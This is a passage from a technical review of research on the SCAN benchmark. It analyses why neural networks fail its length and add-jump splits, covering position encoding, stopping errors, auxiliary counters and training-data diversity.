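Compound divergence does not fully predict accuracy on SCAN's original splits, where accuracy falls faster with rising divergence than it does on the specially built splits. On add-jump, for example, accuracy is very low even though compound divergence is fairly low. Keysers and colleagues note that add-jump's atom divergence is higher, at 0.08, and that such splits deliberately target one problem. An average over all compounds can hide this kind of problem, because a split may remove only a few compounds from training but make every test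 command depend on them. Moisio and colleagues dispute that compound divergence captures the core difficulty at all.

### Whether high scores show that a network learned the rules

In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) raise a different objection to SCAN, that a network could score well with a simple translation strategy that would fail on a more realistic task. They observe that a network can produce most SCAN outputs without keeping track of what it has already written, by moving a pointer along the command, translating one phrase at a time and counting repetitions. No phrase takes more than 24 actions, and a command requires reordering at most once, when it contains "after".

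They tested this by cutting the connections that tell a recurrent network which action it produced last. The comparison below uses gated recurrent units with attention, and each score is an average of three runs:

| SCAN split | Intact network | Connections cut |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Length | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| Add "turn left" | 59.1% | 90.8% |
| Add-jump | 12.5% | 0.7% |

The cut did not change the score on the random split but greatly improved it on "turn left". Bastings and colleagues had predicted that weaker decoders might do better, because a powerful one can pick up accidental regularities in the training outputs.

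They then reversed the task, calling it NACS, so that the network had to recover a command from its actions. To do this, the network must remember what it has already written. For example, four left turns could come from "turn around left" or from two uses of "turn opposite left", and the network must remember which it started writing. On a random split of NACS, the intact network scored 99.8% and the cut one 51.2%, although the two had been indistinguishable on SCAN's random split.

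A perfect score on the random split is thus weak evidence that a network has learned SCAN's rules in a form it could use elsewhere. The low scores need another explanation, because the simple strategy did not solve the length or add-jump splits. A network that moves a pointer along "jump around left thrice" still has to apply "thrice" to a phrase it was never paired with in training.

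## Experiments that change the model

A low exact-match score on the length split can mean that the network wrote the wrong actions or that it stopped in the wrong place. To tell these errors apart, researchers change one part of the network, retrain it on the same commands and see which errors disappear. They have also done this on the add-jump split.

### Taking away the decision to stop

Newman and colleagues trained Transformers with absolute position encoding on the original length split and on their ten splits with higher cutoffs. They compared three conditions:

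1. The network trains with an EOS token after every output, and must produce that token itself at test time.
2. The same network takes the oracle-length test.
3. A different network trains on outputs without EOS tokens, so it never learns to stop. The researchers cut its outputs at the correct length.

The table gives the median percentage of correct outputs over five runs at several cutoffs. At the original cutoff of 22 actions, the scores were 0%, 53% and 58%.

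| Longest training output | Normal test | Correct length supplied | No EOS in training, correct length supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 53 | 58 |
| 24 | 5 | 51 | 54 |
| 26 | 0 | 76 | 82 |
| 28 | 0 | 57 | 85 |
| 33 | 0 | 77 | 100 |
| 40 | 0 | 97 | 100 |

The last row isolates the stopping problem best. Only 128 SCAN commands have outputs of more than 40 actions. Each joins two of the eight phrases that take 24 actions, such as "jump around left thrice", for a total of 48. At a cutoff of 40, each of these eight phrases occurs in 377 training commands, so the network has plenty of examples of both halves of every test command. It still scores 0% on the normal test, but 97% when the researchers decide when the output stops, so nearly all its failures at this cutoff come from not stopping in the right place.

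Removing the EOS token from training usually helps more than blocking it at test time. At a cutoff of 28, for example, the network scores 57% when EOS is blocked at test time and 85% when it is removed from training, so learning to stop must also affect which actions the network chooses. Newman and colleagues argue that a network trained to predict EOS learns to track how much it has written, in a way that fails on longer outputs. A network trained without EOS is useful only for diagnosis, since it can't end an output without help.

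### Relative position encoding

Csordás and colleagues trace the stopping problem to absolute position encoding. With a cutoff of 22, training outputs contain at most 22 actions, so any token in 23rd place is EOS. A network that receives a separate code for each position can learn to stop when it receives the 23rd code, without checking whether it has finished the command.

Relative encoding removes that cue by supplying distances instead. In a simple version, the attention score between tokens *i* and *j* is

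score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(i − j)

The first term is the usual comparison of query and key, and b is a learned number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so a token two positions back has the same b at the 30th action as at the 10th. The network still hasn't been trained on very long distances, but SCAN depends mostly on short ones.

Csordás and colleagues used a more elaborate version of relative encoding from Transformer-XL, a language model for long texts. They also gave the encoder and decoder three layers each instead of two and made parts of each layer narrower, which left the network about 30% smaller than Newman and colleagues' network. To check that these changes weren't responsible for any gain, they trained the same network with absolute encoding. All their networks had to produce the EOS token themselves.

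The table gives the median percentage over five runs. The second column, calculated from the grammar, shows how far beyond the training limit the test set starts.

| Longest training output | Shortest test output | Standard, absolute | Universal, absolute | Standard, relative | Universal, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 24 | 25 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 25 | 26 | 19 | 14 | 31 | 71 |
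| 26 | 27 | 29 | 21 | 61 | 100 |
| 27 | 28 | 30 | 26 | 100 | 100 |
| 28 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 32 | 24 | 6 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 | 33 | 36 | 35 | 94 | 100 |
| 33 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 36 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

At a cutoff of 40, relative encoding raises the score from 0% to 100% without any information about the correct length. The networks in each comparison have the same settings except for the encoding, so the improvement is strong evidence that absolute encoding causes the stopping problem in Transformers.

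The seemingly erratic scores with absolute encoding track the gap between the first two columns. Every score is zero where the shortest test output is at least three actions longer than the longest training output, and the highest scores occur where it is only one action longer. At a cutoff of 32 actions, for example, 256 of the 704 test commands (36.4%) have outputs of 33 actions, and the two networks with absolute encoding score 36% and 35%. The network of Newman and colleagues also scored 35% at this cutoff. These networks can probably produce outputs one action longer than the longest in training, but not much longer.

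Universal Transformers do better than standard ones at cutoffs of 25 and 26 when both have relative encoding. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is because each layer of a standard Transformer has to learn operations separately, so an operation learned in one layer may not be available in another. A Universal Transformer shares its weights across layers, so it can apply what it learns at any layer. But sharing weights makes no difference at a cutoff of 22, where both models score only 20%, or at 24, where both score only 12%.

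### Comparing the scores with the missing phrases

The two low scores match the share of test commands that contain none of the eight long phrases. That share is 19.8% at a cutoff of 22 and 12.5% at a cutoff of 24. With relative encoding, the network seems to solve all of these commands and almost none of the others.

The next row of the table supports this explanation. When the cutoff rises from 24 to 25, the longest training output grows by one action, while the number of training commands with a long phrase grows from eight to 200. The relative Universal Transformer's score rises from 12% to 71%. One extra action is unlikely to explain such a large gain, but 192 new examples of a pattern found in most of the test set could.

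A similar count may explain the scores of about 58% that Newman and colleagues obtained by supplying the correct length. Consider two commands that contain the same long phrase:

- "Walk and jump around left thrice" requires WALK, then LTURN JUMP 12 times. A network that writes WALK and then repeats LTURN JUMP indefinitely gets this right if someone cuts its output after 25 actions.
- "Jump around left thrice and walk" requires LTURN JUMP 12 times, then WALK. The network has to switch to WALK after exactly 24 actions, and cutting the output after the 25th doesn't help it find that point.

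Supplying the length should therefore help with commands where the agent carries out the only long phrase last. Eight commands consist of a long phrase alone. In another 1,504, the agent carries out a long phrase after one of the 94 other phrases (with two connectives, 2 × 94 × 8 = 1,504). Adding these 1,512 commands to the 776 without a long phrase gives 2,288, or 58.4% of the test set.

At a cutoff of 24, the eight single phrases move into the training set, and the same sum gives 448 + 1,504 = 1,952 commands, or 54.5%. The Transformers trained without EOS scored 58% and 54%.

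Endless repetition earns credit on another 96 commands. For example, the entire output for "jump around left thrice and jump left" is LTURN JUMP repeated 13 times. Including these commands brings the totals to 60.8% and 57.1%. The LSTMs that Newman and colleagues trained without EOS scored 61% and 57%.

| | Cutoff 22 | Cutoff 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Test commands without a long phrase | 19.8% | 12.5% |
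| Score: relative Transformers, normal test | 20% | 12% |
| Also counting commands with a long phrase only at the end | 58.4% | 54.5% |
| Score: Transformer without EOS, length supplied | 58% | 54% |
| Also counting commands that repeat one pair of actions throughout | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| Score: LSTM without EOS, length supplied | 61% | 57% |

This comparison of published scores with counts from the grammar does not appear in any of the papers. The fit is close, but the scores are medians for whole test sets, and a different selection of commands could produce similar totals. It is also unclear why the Transformer should fail on the last 96 commands if the LSTM solves them. A breakdown of the results by command would test the explanation directly.

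The LSTM's outputs provide some direct evidence for this. Newman and colleagues observed that the LSTM trained without EOS succeeds by repeating its last few tokens to complete a "thrice" phrase. In both examples they print, the long phrase comes last.

If this explanation is right, the oracle-length test supplies part of the answer. "Twice" and "thrice" differ only in the number of repetitions, and when the repeated phrase comes last, the total length determines that number. A network can then produce the correct output for "jump around left thrice" without having learned how "thrice" applies to "jump around left". Of the 58% that the Transformer gets right, about 20 points would come from commands where its only problem was knowing when to stop, and the other 38 from commands where the supplied length takes the place of knowing what "thrice" means.

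### Larger networks and different attention

If missing phrases explain the limit near 20%, other design changes should hit the same limit. In *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021), Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues tested 21 Transformer configurations on 12 tasks, including the length and add-jump splits. They trained every network from scratch and averaged results over at least three runs.

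The simplest network, with two layers and absolute position encoding, scored 0.0% on the length split. Six kinds of relative position encoding raised this to between 3.2% and 9.1%. Adding a mechanism for copying words from the input to the output helped on several other tasks but lowered the score on this one, where there is nothing to copy because SCAN's commands and actions have no words in common.

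Extra depth had a larger effect. Going from two layers to four raised one such network's score from 4.3% to 17.0%. The best result, 19.6%, came from a network with six wider layers that shared weights. No configuration scored above 19.8%, which is the share of commands without a long phrase.

The add-jump scores barely changed, and the best was 1.7%. Ontañón and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is learning to use a symbol that appears very few times in training. But the standard training file repeats the "jump" pair many times, so the obstacle is more likely the word's lack of varied contexts than its frequency.

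A change to attention produced a similar pattern. A standard attention head always pairs one way of choosing which tokens to attend to with one kind of information to take from them. *Compositional Attention* (Mittal, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) lets the network combine any way of choosing tokens with any kind of information. At a length cutoff of 22, versions of this network scored between 0% and 2%, against 1% for an ordinary Universal Transformer. At a cutoff of 27, the best version scored 49%, against 22% for the Universal Transformer.

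The gain appeared only once the training set contained many examples of the long phrases, and it shrank at higher cutoffs. At a cutoff of 28, the best version scored 10% and the ordinary network 2%. Mittal and colleagues also list a cutoff of 29, where the best score was 13%. No SCAN output has exactly 29 actions, so both cutoffs produce the same split, and the difference between 10% and 13% gives an idea of how much the scores vary by chance.

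### Newer ways of encoding position

Researchers are still looking for position encodings that cope with longer sequences. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) replace the usual indices 1, 2, 3 and so on with random numbers. For a training sequence of *n* tokens, they draw *n* numbers between 0 and 1, sort them and multiply them by 1,000. At test time, they space the indices evenly over the same range. The indices of a longer sequence are closer together, but they all stay within the range used in training.

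Shimizu and colleagues tested the method on SCAN with a 12-layer decoder-only Transformer and a cutoff of 25. This cutoff avoids the hardest condition because the training set already includes the long phrases. They report the SCAN scores only in a plot. Across all their tasks, they describe the method as at least as good as using no position encoding, which earlier work had found to be a strong option for decoder-only networks. Combining the method with ALiBi, which reduces attention to distant tokens, improved on ALiBi alone but was less effective on SCAN than using no position encoding.

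The only SCAN error shown in the paper is for "look around right thrice and turn opposite right", which both the new method and the ordinary encoding get wrong. The long phrase comes first, so the network itself must determine when to move on to the second phrase. A single example proves little, but it is the kind of error we would expect from the counts above.

*Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on a modified version of the length split. Its method, PRISM, replaces each token's fixed position with a set of probabilities over possible positions. The network updates these probabilities at each token, and learns when to move the position forward, move it back, keep it or reset it to zero. It can therefore start counting again at the beginning of a phrase.

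Lee also changed the task, however. The network has to write intermediate steps before the final actions:

1. It rewrites "walk around left thrice" as "walk around left + walk around left + walk around left".
2. It translates each copy of "walk around left" into eight actions.

The first step still applies "thrice" to an unfamiliar phrase, but the network only has to copy three words three times. The second step uses a phrase that is common in training. These intermediate steps break a missing phrase into easier parts and show the network how "thrice" works in every training example that contains it, so the result is not comparable with scores on the ordinary length split. Lee also averages the three best test scores reached during training, which favors the method.

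### Learning that "jump" is a verb

Relative encoding and extra depth leave add-jump scores near zero, so that split needs different changes. Chaabouni and colleagues borrowed ideas from convolutional networks, which had scored 69.2% on it. A convolutional layer combines only nearby words, and its gates control how much of the result passes to the next layer. Since SCAN depends mostly on neighboring words, a network that attends to every word may pick up irrelevant patterns among distant ones.

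They added a gate to each attention layer, in the form of a single learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the layer's output. They then combined the gate with one of three ways to make attention more local:

- They replaced attention within the command, and within the output, with convolution.
- They blocked attention to tokens beyond a fixed distance of two, four or six.
- They added a learned number for each distance, as in the formula for relative encoding above, so that the network could decide how local to be.

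The table gives the average percentage for the best settings, chosen on the test set as in their baseline, with standard errors over three runs.

| Network | Add-jump | "(verb) around right" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 3.4 ± 2.0 | 97.6 ± 1.5 |
| Gate only | 17.2 ± 5.8 | 85.2 ± 10.0 |
| Gate and convolution | 25.7 ± 20.4 | 38.4 ± 7.8 |
| Gate and fixed distance limit | 33.6 ± 9.5 | 97.6 ± 1.3 |
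| Gate and learned distance numbers | 43.0 ± 9.5 | 92.6 ± 2.8 |

The best combination raised accuracy on the add-jump split from 3.4% to 43.0%. Local attention gave no improvement without the gate, so neither change explains the gain by itself. The standard error of 9.5 points over three runs implies a standard deviation of about 16 points, so even the best design does not solve the split reliably.

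None of the changes improved the score on "(verb) around right", where the plain Transformer was already close to perfect. Replacing attention with convolution made that score much worse. On the length split, the best combination of changes did no better than the plain Transformer, which scored about 10%.

A more direct solution is to separate a word's grammatical role from its meaning. In *Inducing Transformer's Compositional Generalization Ability via Auxiliary Sequence Prediction Tasks*, Jiang and Bansal adapted such a design from a recurrent network that Li and colleagues published in 2019. Each input word gets two vectors, a functional one for its role and a primitive one for its meaning. For "jump twice", the network works roughly as follows:

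1. The encoder processes only the functional vectors. If "jump" has nearly the same functional vector as "walk", the encoder treats "jump twice" like "walk twice".
2. At each step, the decoder uses the result to decide which word in the command to act on, in this case "jump".
3. A final attention layer retrieves that word's primitive vector, which the network translates into JUMP.

Jiang and Bansal penalized large vectors and added random noise to them during training to keep information about a word's meaning separate from information about the command's structure. The network can then learn the action for "jump" from the one-word command and apply the structure it learned from other verbs.

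This Transformer scored 95.8% on add-jump, but 0% on the length split and under 8% on each of the three splits that Keysers and colleagues built to maximize compound divergence. The two vectors allow the network to use a new word in a familiar phrase, but they don't help it combine words it already knows into new phrases.

Changing the input produced a similar imbalance between splits. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* replaced some words with numbered slots, so part of a command might read "W_1 opposite W_2 twice". The network scored 47.8% on add-jump but 20.4% on "(verb) around right". With about 39% of the training data, it scored 40.7% on add-jump and 9.4% on "(verb) around right".

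Simply giving a Transformer more information about the rules may not help. When Noviello and colleagues placed a library of rule templates in front of each command, scores rose slightly on the length split and fell on the splits that hold out particular words. They concluded that an ordinary Transformer cannot use the templates effectively unless it is specifically trained to.

Changing how the network trains, without changing its design, has also failed on add-jump. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) tested four schedules of weight decay on a two-layer Transformer. Weight decay shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step, which discourages complicated solutions. All four schedules gave a score of zero throughout training. The timing of weight decay had made a difference on another task, where ordinary training could reach either a solution that stored examples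 or one that used the rule.

### Teaching the network to count repetitions

One of the high-divergence splits leaves "jump around left twice" out of training. When given that phrase, the Transformer with two vectors per word sometimes wrote the actions for "jump around left thrice". It seemed to match the new phrase to a similar one from training, without applying "twice" to "jump around left".

Jiang and Bansal therefore added two tasks that required the network to keep track of its progress. With each action, it also had to predict two numbers. One shows how many repetitions remain after the current one, and the other shows how many actions remain in the current repetition. For "walk left thrice", the three outputs are:

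| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | LTURN | WALK | LTURN | WALK | LTURN | WALK |
| Repetitions left | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actions left in this repetition | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The network receives the correct numbers only during training. At test time, it predicts them itself and uses its earlier predictions as input for the next step.

With these two counters, accuracy on the length split rose from 0% to 100% in all five runs. On the three high-divergence splits, average accuracy was 99.9%, 90.1% and 98.2%. In a separate test on the length split, the network scored under 1% with only the first counter, about 25% with only the second and 100% with both.

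The counters address both difficulties in the length split. They let the network recognize the end of a command without relying on output position, since both numbers reach zero when a phrase is complete. They also represent "thrice" in the same way for every phrase. The first counter runs from two to zero for both "jump opposite left thrice", which is common in the training data, and "jump around left thrice", which is missing from it.

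Few of the other designs improve both add-jump and the length split:

| Network | Add-jump (%) | Length, cutoff 22 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with relative encoding and six shared layers | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer with a gate and learned distance numbers | 43.0 | about 10 |
| Recurrent network with two vectors per word | 98.8 | 20.3 |
| Transformer with two vectors per word | 95.8 | 0.0 |
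| The same Transformer with both counters | 98.3 | 100.0 |

The first and fourth rows show opposite patterns. Relative encoding with enough depth removes the stopping problem but leaves "jump" unsolved, while using two vectors per word solves "jump" but does not help with length. The recurrent network in the third row also solves add-jump, but it scores about 20% on the length split, close to the share of commands without a long phrase. These results are hard to explain by a single weakness that all the hard splits expose to different degrees.

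The correct numbers for the counters are extra information that ordinary SCAN training does not provide. Jiang and Bansal generated them automatically from SCAN's grammar, and they acknowledge that natural language would require some approximation of its grammar instead. The numbers effectively mark where each repetition begins and ends, which the network would otherwise have to work out from the actions.

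This information matters more than the number of examples. With only 849 training commands, or 5% of the usual set, and counters for all of them, the network scored 99.7% on the length split. Adding the other 16,000 or so commands without counters lowered the score to 60.5%. Jiang and Bansal believe that examples without counters encourage the network to match whole commands to stored patterns. A small Transformer can therefore solve the length split, at least with two vectors per word, but ordinary training does not require it to break the commands into the right parts.

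## Experiments that change the training data

Jiang and Bansal's counters gave the network information that ordinary SCAN data lack. Other researchers keep the network the same and change its training commands. If a network fails because several rules fit its training set, commands that rule out the wrong ones should help.

### Adding examples of a missing phrase

Loula and colleagues returned to "(verb) around right", the split on which their LSTM scored about 2%. This time they tested the network only on the 1,173 commands that contain "jump around right", and included zero, one, two or three other verbs with "around right" in the training data. Including just "look" was enough for almost perfect accuracy on the test commands.

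That verb adds 1,065 commands to the training set. To see how many of them the network needed, Loula and colleagues added random samples of between one and 1,024. Accuracy reached about 70% with 64 added commands and peaked with 512.

They found the 70% impressive but took the gradual rise as a sign that the network had not learned a general rule. A learner that understood "around" and "right" separately would need few or no examples of the two together. The LSTM seemed instead to learn about specific cases as examples accumulated.

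This reading is only partly convincing, because no training command contained "jump around right", so the network can't have succeeded by storing whole commands. It must have learned a pattern for "around right" that also works with a new verb.

Adding more commands also meant that the network trained on "around right" more often. Loula and colleagues always trained it on 100,000 examples in total, counting repeats. With 64 added commands in a training set of 15,289, only about 420 examples contained "around right". With 512, about 3,250 did. The slow rise could therefore reflect too little training on "around right", and they report no run that repeats a small sample more often. An average over five runs can also rise smoothly even if each run improves suddenly at a different point.

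The results suggest that the LSTM had no strong initial preference for treating "left" and "right" alike, because if it had, a few examples would have been enough. They don't show whether it learned one rule for "around" or a separate rule for each direction, since both would give the same score.

### Adding verbs

Add-jump poses a different problem, because the network has to learn that "jump" is a verb like "walk". Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tested whether more verbs would make this easier. They added verbs such as "swim" and "clap" that follow the same rules as "walk", and removed enough of the original commands that the training set didn't grow. "Jump" still appeared only as a one-word command, and the test set stayed the same. The accuracy of both Transformers and LSTMs rose with the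 number of verbs until it was nearly perfect.

With 100 ordinary verbs in training, the result also held in harder conditions. When ten verbs appeared only as one-word commands, the best Transformer correctly translated 94.5% of 77,060 longer commands that contained them. The result also held when "jump twice" replaced "jump" as the only training example containing that verb. With the original three verbs, accuracy was near zero after that replacement.

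The new verbs helped only if they appeared in enough different commands. With many verbs, each in a modest number of commands, about 2,000 training examples were enough for a high score. Transformers struggled when the examples were very unevenly distributed, with 10% of the verbs appearing in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten each and the rest in only one each.

A two-stage experiment gives the clearest evidence that the Transformer's design is not the obstacle. Patel and colleagues first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then continued training on the original add-jump data. The network did very badly on the test when they let all the weights change in the second stage, but was nearly perfect when they froze the encoder and decoder so that only the word vectors and the output layer could change. A Transformer can therefore fit the original training set and pass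 the test, but ordinary training on that set does not produce such a solution.

How often the action appears in training also matters. When Patel and colleagues changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK, a Transformer was nearly perfect without any extra verbs, even though "jump" still appeared only by itself. This supports Lake and Baroni's explanation that networks do well on the "turn left" split because its action is common in training.

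The results in *From SCAN to Real Data* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) benefited from the same effect. The researchers introduced synonyms for familiar verbs, such as "jump_0" for "jump", with one training example each. Transformers then correctly translated between 91% and 97% of new commands containing the synonyms. Patel and colleagues argue that this does not test learning from a single example, because the network has already produced JUMP in many contexts.

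### Variety, size and difficulty

In *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality*, Jiang, Zhou and Bansal (2022) created new words automatically. Their method finds each input word that always occurs with one action, such as "walk" with WALK, and makes variants of both. It can turn "walk left twice" into "walk0 left twice", with the output LTURN WALK0 LTURN WALK0. In *Data Factors for Better Compositional Generalization*, Zhou, Jiang and Bansal (2023) used the same method to make training sets 2, 20 and 200 times as complex. The table gives the average percentage for Transformers over five runs, with standard deviations.

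| Training data | Add-jump | "(verb) around right" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.5 ± 1.7 | 19.9 ± 10.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, five variants per word | 63.7 ± 15.5 | 84.5 ± 15.3 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2× | 77.4 ± 17.7 | 73.0 ± 20.1 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 20× | 99.7 ± 0.3 | 99.4 ± 0.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues, 200× | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 99.0 ± 1.0 |

The larger sets contain both more words and more examples. To separate these effects, Zhou and colleagues cut the 20-fold set down to the size of the twofold set but kept its wider vocabulary. All these networks trained for the same number of steps. Accuracy on "(verb) around right" was 96.1%, against 73.0% for the twofold set and 99.4% for the full 20-fold set, so most of the gain came from the wider vocabulary.

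The Transformers in the table have three layers. In the same study, six-layer Transformers trained on the original data averaged 52.4% on this split, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so depth may explain part of the gap between published baseline scores.

Jiang and colleagues propose two conditions for extending a construction to a new word. The construction must appear in training with enough different words, and the new word must share enough contexts with those words. In add-jump, the second condition is harder to meet, because the only context "jump" shares with other verbs is the one-word command. In "(verb) around right", the first condition is harder to meet, because "around" occurs with only one direction in training, although "left" and "right" share many contexts.

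It is unclear why extra verbs would help with a missing direction. The method may also have varied the directions. The rule for finding replaceable words returned six pairs on add-jump, and SCAN has only six actions, so the pairs must include "left" and "right". Variants such as "left0" would give the network examples of "around" with several directions. But this explanation is uncertain, because Jiang and colleagues count only 15 new words at five per original, which suggests that they varied just three words.

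Another result is harder to explain by "around" occurring with new words. Zhou and colleagues copied the entire vocabulary many times, so that "walk left and jump twice" also appeared as "walk2 left2 and2 jump2 twice2". Each copy has the same gap as the original, since "around2" occurs with "left2" but never with "right2". With a 200-fold version, accuracy on "(verb) around right" still rose from 19.9% to 95.5%.

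Zhou and colleagues attribute such gains to the difficulty of memorization. Each copy adds examples that a network would have to store separately, while one shared set of rules would cover them all. They also tested the opposite condition on GeoQuery, a dataset of questions about US geography, by making some examples recur much more often early in training. Accuracy fell from 42.4% to 24.8% when they started with a fifth of the examples, and to 1.7% when they started with a fifth of the place names and similar terms.

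A large vocabulary was not always enough for the network to generalize well. Zhou and colleagues used SCAN*, an extended version of the language with 200 verbs and any number of "and"s and "after"s. They varied the difficulty of the training commands and tested the network on "jump". Accuracy was 16.7% when training commands could have up to 500 words, 47.3% when the limit was 62 words, and 49.1% when each command contained at most two different verbs. Simpler commands probably make it easier for the network to learn which word produces which action.

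### Generating the missing examples

Some augmentation methods score well by adding the kind of command that the split was designed to exclude. GECA (Andreas, 2020) swaps fragments that occur in similar contexts. Because "jump" and "walk" both appear as complete commands, GECA can turn "walk twice" into "jump twice" and add it to the training set. Patel and colleagues object that a network trained on such examples no longer has to generalize from "jump" alone.

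Akyürek, Akyürek and Andreas (2020), in *Learning to Recombine and Resample Data for Compositional Generalization*, replaced the fixed exchange rule with a network that learns to build new examples from pairs of old ones. Adding 400 generated examples to an LSTM's training data raised its accuracy from 0% to between 87% and 88% on add-jump, and from 0% to between 75% and 82% on "(verb) around right". Only 74% of the new generated examples were exactly right on add-jump, and 40% on the other split.

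Jiang and colleagues tested whether such methods teach a network to handle verbs in general. They added "dax" to the augmented add-jump training sets as a one-word command, then tested it in longer commands. A Transformer trained with GECA scored 87% on "jump" but 6.3% on "dax". One trained with the method of Akyürek and colleagues scored 88% on "jump" and 7.9% on "dax". Transformers trained with Jiang and colleagues' own two variants, which add new verbs, scored 63.7% and 65.4% on "dax". Adding new verbs therefore taught a more general ability, while the other two methods mainly supplied the missing "jump" commands.

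### Adding new constructions

Adding more verbs to the training data helps a network use a new verb, but many of SCAN's difficulties involve phrases. Jiang and colleagues tested an LSTM on the high-divergence splits and found no improvement from their variants. Moisio and colleagues argue that variety has to increase in the category the new item belongs to. They call this type diversity and measure it by counting the different ways a grammar can build a member of the category. For example, "walk left" and "run left" use the same construction, while "walk around left" uses a different one.

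They tested the idea on three categories, one nested inside the next:

| Category | Number of new members | Held-out member | Its only training command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs | 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 | "jump" | jump |
| Phrase constructions | 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 | "opposite" | walk opposite right |
| Clause constructions | 0, 4, 8 or 16 | "vp2vp3vp1" | vp2vp3vp1 walk look run |

Each new phrase construction has an invented marker word and its own order of turns and actions. For instance, "walk avaa left" translates to LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. The letters "a" and "v" help human readers, but the network treats "avaa" as a single symbol and must learn its meaning from examples. The clause constructions replace "twice" and "thrice", and repeat or reorder three phrases. "Vp2vp3vp1", for example, puts the second phrase first, the third next and the first last.

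Combining the numbers in the table in every possible way gives 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 training sets. Moisio and colleagues trained 14 Transformers on each set, each from a different random starting point, and tested all 1,680 networks on the same test set. The networks had about a million parameters and relative position encoding. The training sets ranged from about 441,000 to 468,000 tokens, except the one with no additions, which had 388,000.

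In all three categories, accuracy on the held-out member was between 0% and 3% when the category had few members, and rose to between 60% and 90% as the category gained members. Moisio and colleagues found no significant difference between verbs and larger structures. They conclude that earlier studies found structures harder because the datasets in those studies contained many words but few constructions.

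The test of "opposite" differs from the original template split, where the training data includes thousands of commands with "opposite left". In the new test, "opposite" occurs in one training command, "walk opposite right". The network has to generalize from that command and its output, RTURN RTURN WALK, to uses of "opposite" with "left", with other verbs and inside longer commands.

The new test therefore resembles add-jump, with a modifier in place of a verb. The invented constructions help by showing that a word in this position can specify an order of turns and actions. But they don't show that "left" and "right" should behave alike after a familiar modifier, which is what the original split tests. Every construction also has its own marker word, so the comparison between words and structures may understate how hard structures are without one.

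Moisio and colleagues' results on the COGS test that moves phrases like "a cat on a mat" from object to subject partly address that concern. Adding participial phrases, adjectives, relative clauses and plurals to the training data raised accuracy from 1.7% to 69.3%. Adding two artificial noun constructions and more verb tenses then raised it to 92.4%. Two controls support their explanation. Enlarging the original dataset by 60% with different words made no difference, and the extra verb tenses, which don't diversify noun phrases, had no clear effect.

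The position of the new phrases also mattered. In a preliminary experiment, adding phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as both subjects and objects raised accuracy from 0% to 32.0%, while adding them only as subjects gave 0.2%. Without a shared position, the training data gave the network little basis for treating the new phrases and the held-out ones as the same kind of phrase.

Variety in other categories had a weaker and less consistent effect. With ten new verbs and no new clause constructions, adding 90 phrase constructions raised accuracy on "jump" from 3% to 14%, but with 90 new verbs, the same addition lowered accuracy from 93% to 76%. The training sets were nearly fixed in size, so each new construction left fewer examples of the others.

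Accuracy on "opposite" also stopped improving after 60 new phrase constructions. "Opposite" produces three actions, and only five other three-action orders contain both a turn and the verb. Training sets with 30 new constructions already included all five, so later additions were longer and less similar to "opposite".

These results are evidence against a fixed inability to generalize, because the same kind of Transformer fails or succeeds depending on whether its training data make a category apparent. But it may need dozens of examples of a category where a person might need only a few, and its results vary widely with its random initialization. Moisio and colleagues stress that accuracy usually levels off below 100%, and they don't claim that more varied data would produce human-level generalization.

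### The conflict with compound divergence

In the 120 SCAN variants, accuracy rose with compound divergence, whereas Keysers and colleagues found that it falls. The average correlation between the two was 0.94 for verbs, 0.96 for phrase constructions and 0.89 for clause constructions.

Divergence increases because new verbs add combinations that never occur in the test set, so the combinations that training and test share make up a smaller part of the training data. If each shared combination became ten times rarer in training, the overlap in the formula would fall by about a fifth, since 0.1^0.1 ≈ 0.79. Yet the test would be no harder, and the network would have more evidence of how verbs behave.

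Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure of difficulty. Keysers and colleagues could reply that their method requires low atom divergence, and that atom divergence also rises in the new variants. Compound divergence may still be useful for comparing splits of one fixed language. But the results show that a larger difference between training and test combinations does not always make generalization harder.

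### Whether variety helps with longer outputs

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about output length. Moisio and colleagues deliberately kept the average output between 17.1 and 18.0 tokens in all but one training set, and the other studies mainly tested new words or the phrase "around right".

Zhou and colleagues tested length generalization on SCAN* by training Transformers with relative position encoding on commands up to a certain length and testing them on commands up to twice as long. Accuracy was about 15% when the training limit was 62 words and over 80% when it was 250. But they made the shorter training sets by repeatedly cutting the longer commands in half, so the 62-word set contained about a quarter as much text as the 250-word set. Training on more text may explain some of the improvement.

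SCAN* commands also get longer by joining more phrases, not by using longer ones. The result is therefore relevant to the one-fifth of the length split's test commands that join familiar phrases, but not to the other four-fifths, which contain "thrice" phrases missing from training.

The original length split already shows "thrice" with 26 of the 34 basic phrases, so the number of different phrases alone doesn't ensure success. But those 26 phrases come from only a few constructions, as Moisio and colleagues count them. None of these studies tried a direct test, which would add invented constructions with short outputs, use them with "thrice" and keep the limit at 22 actions.

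## Errors and internal states of trained models

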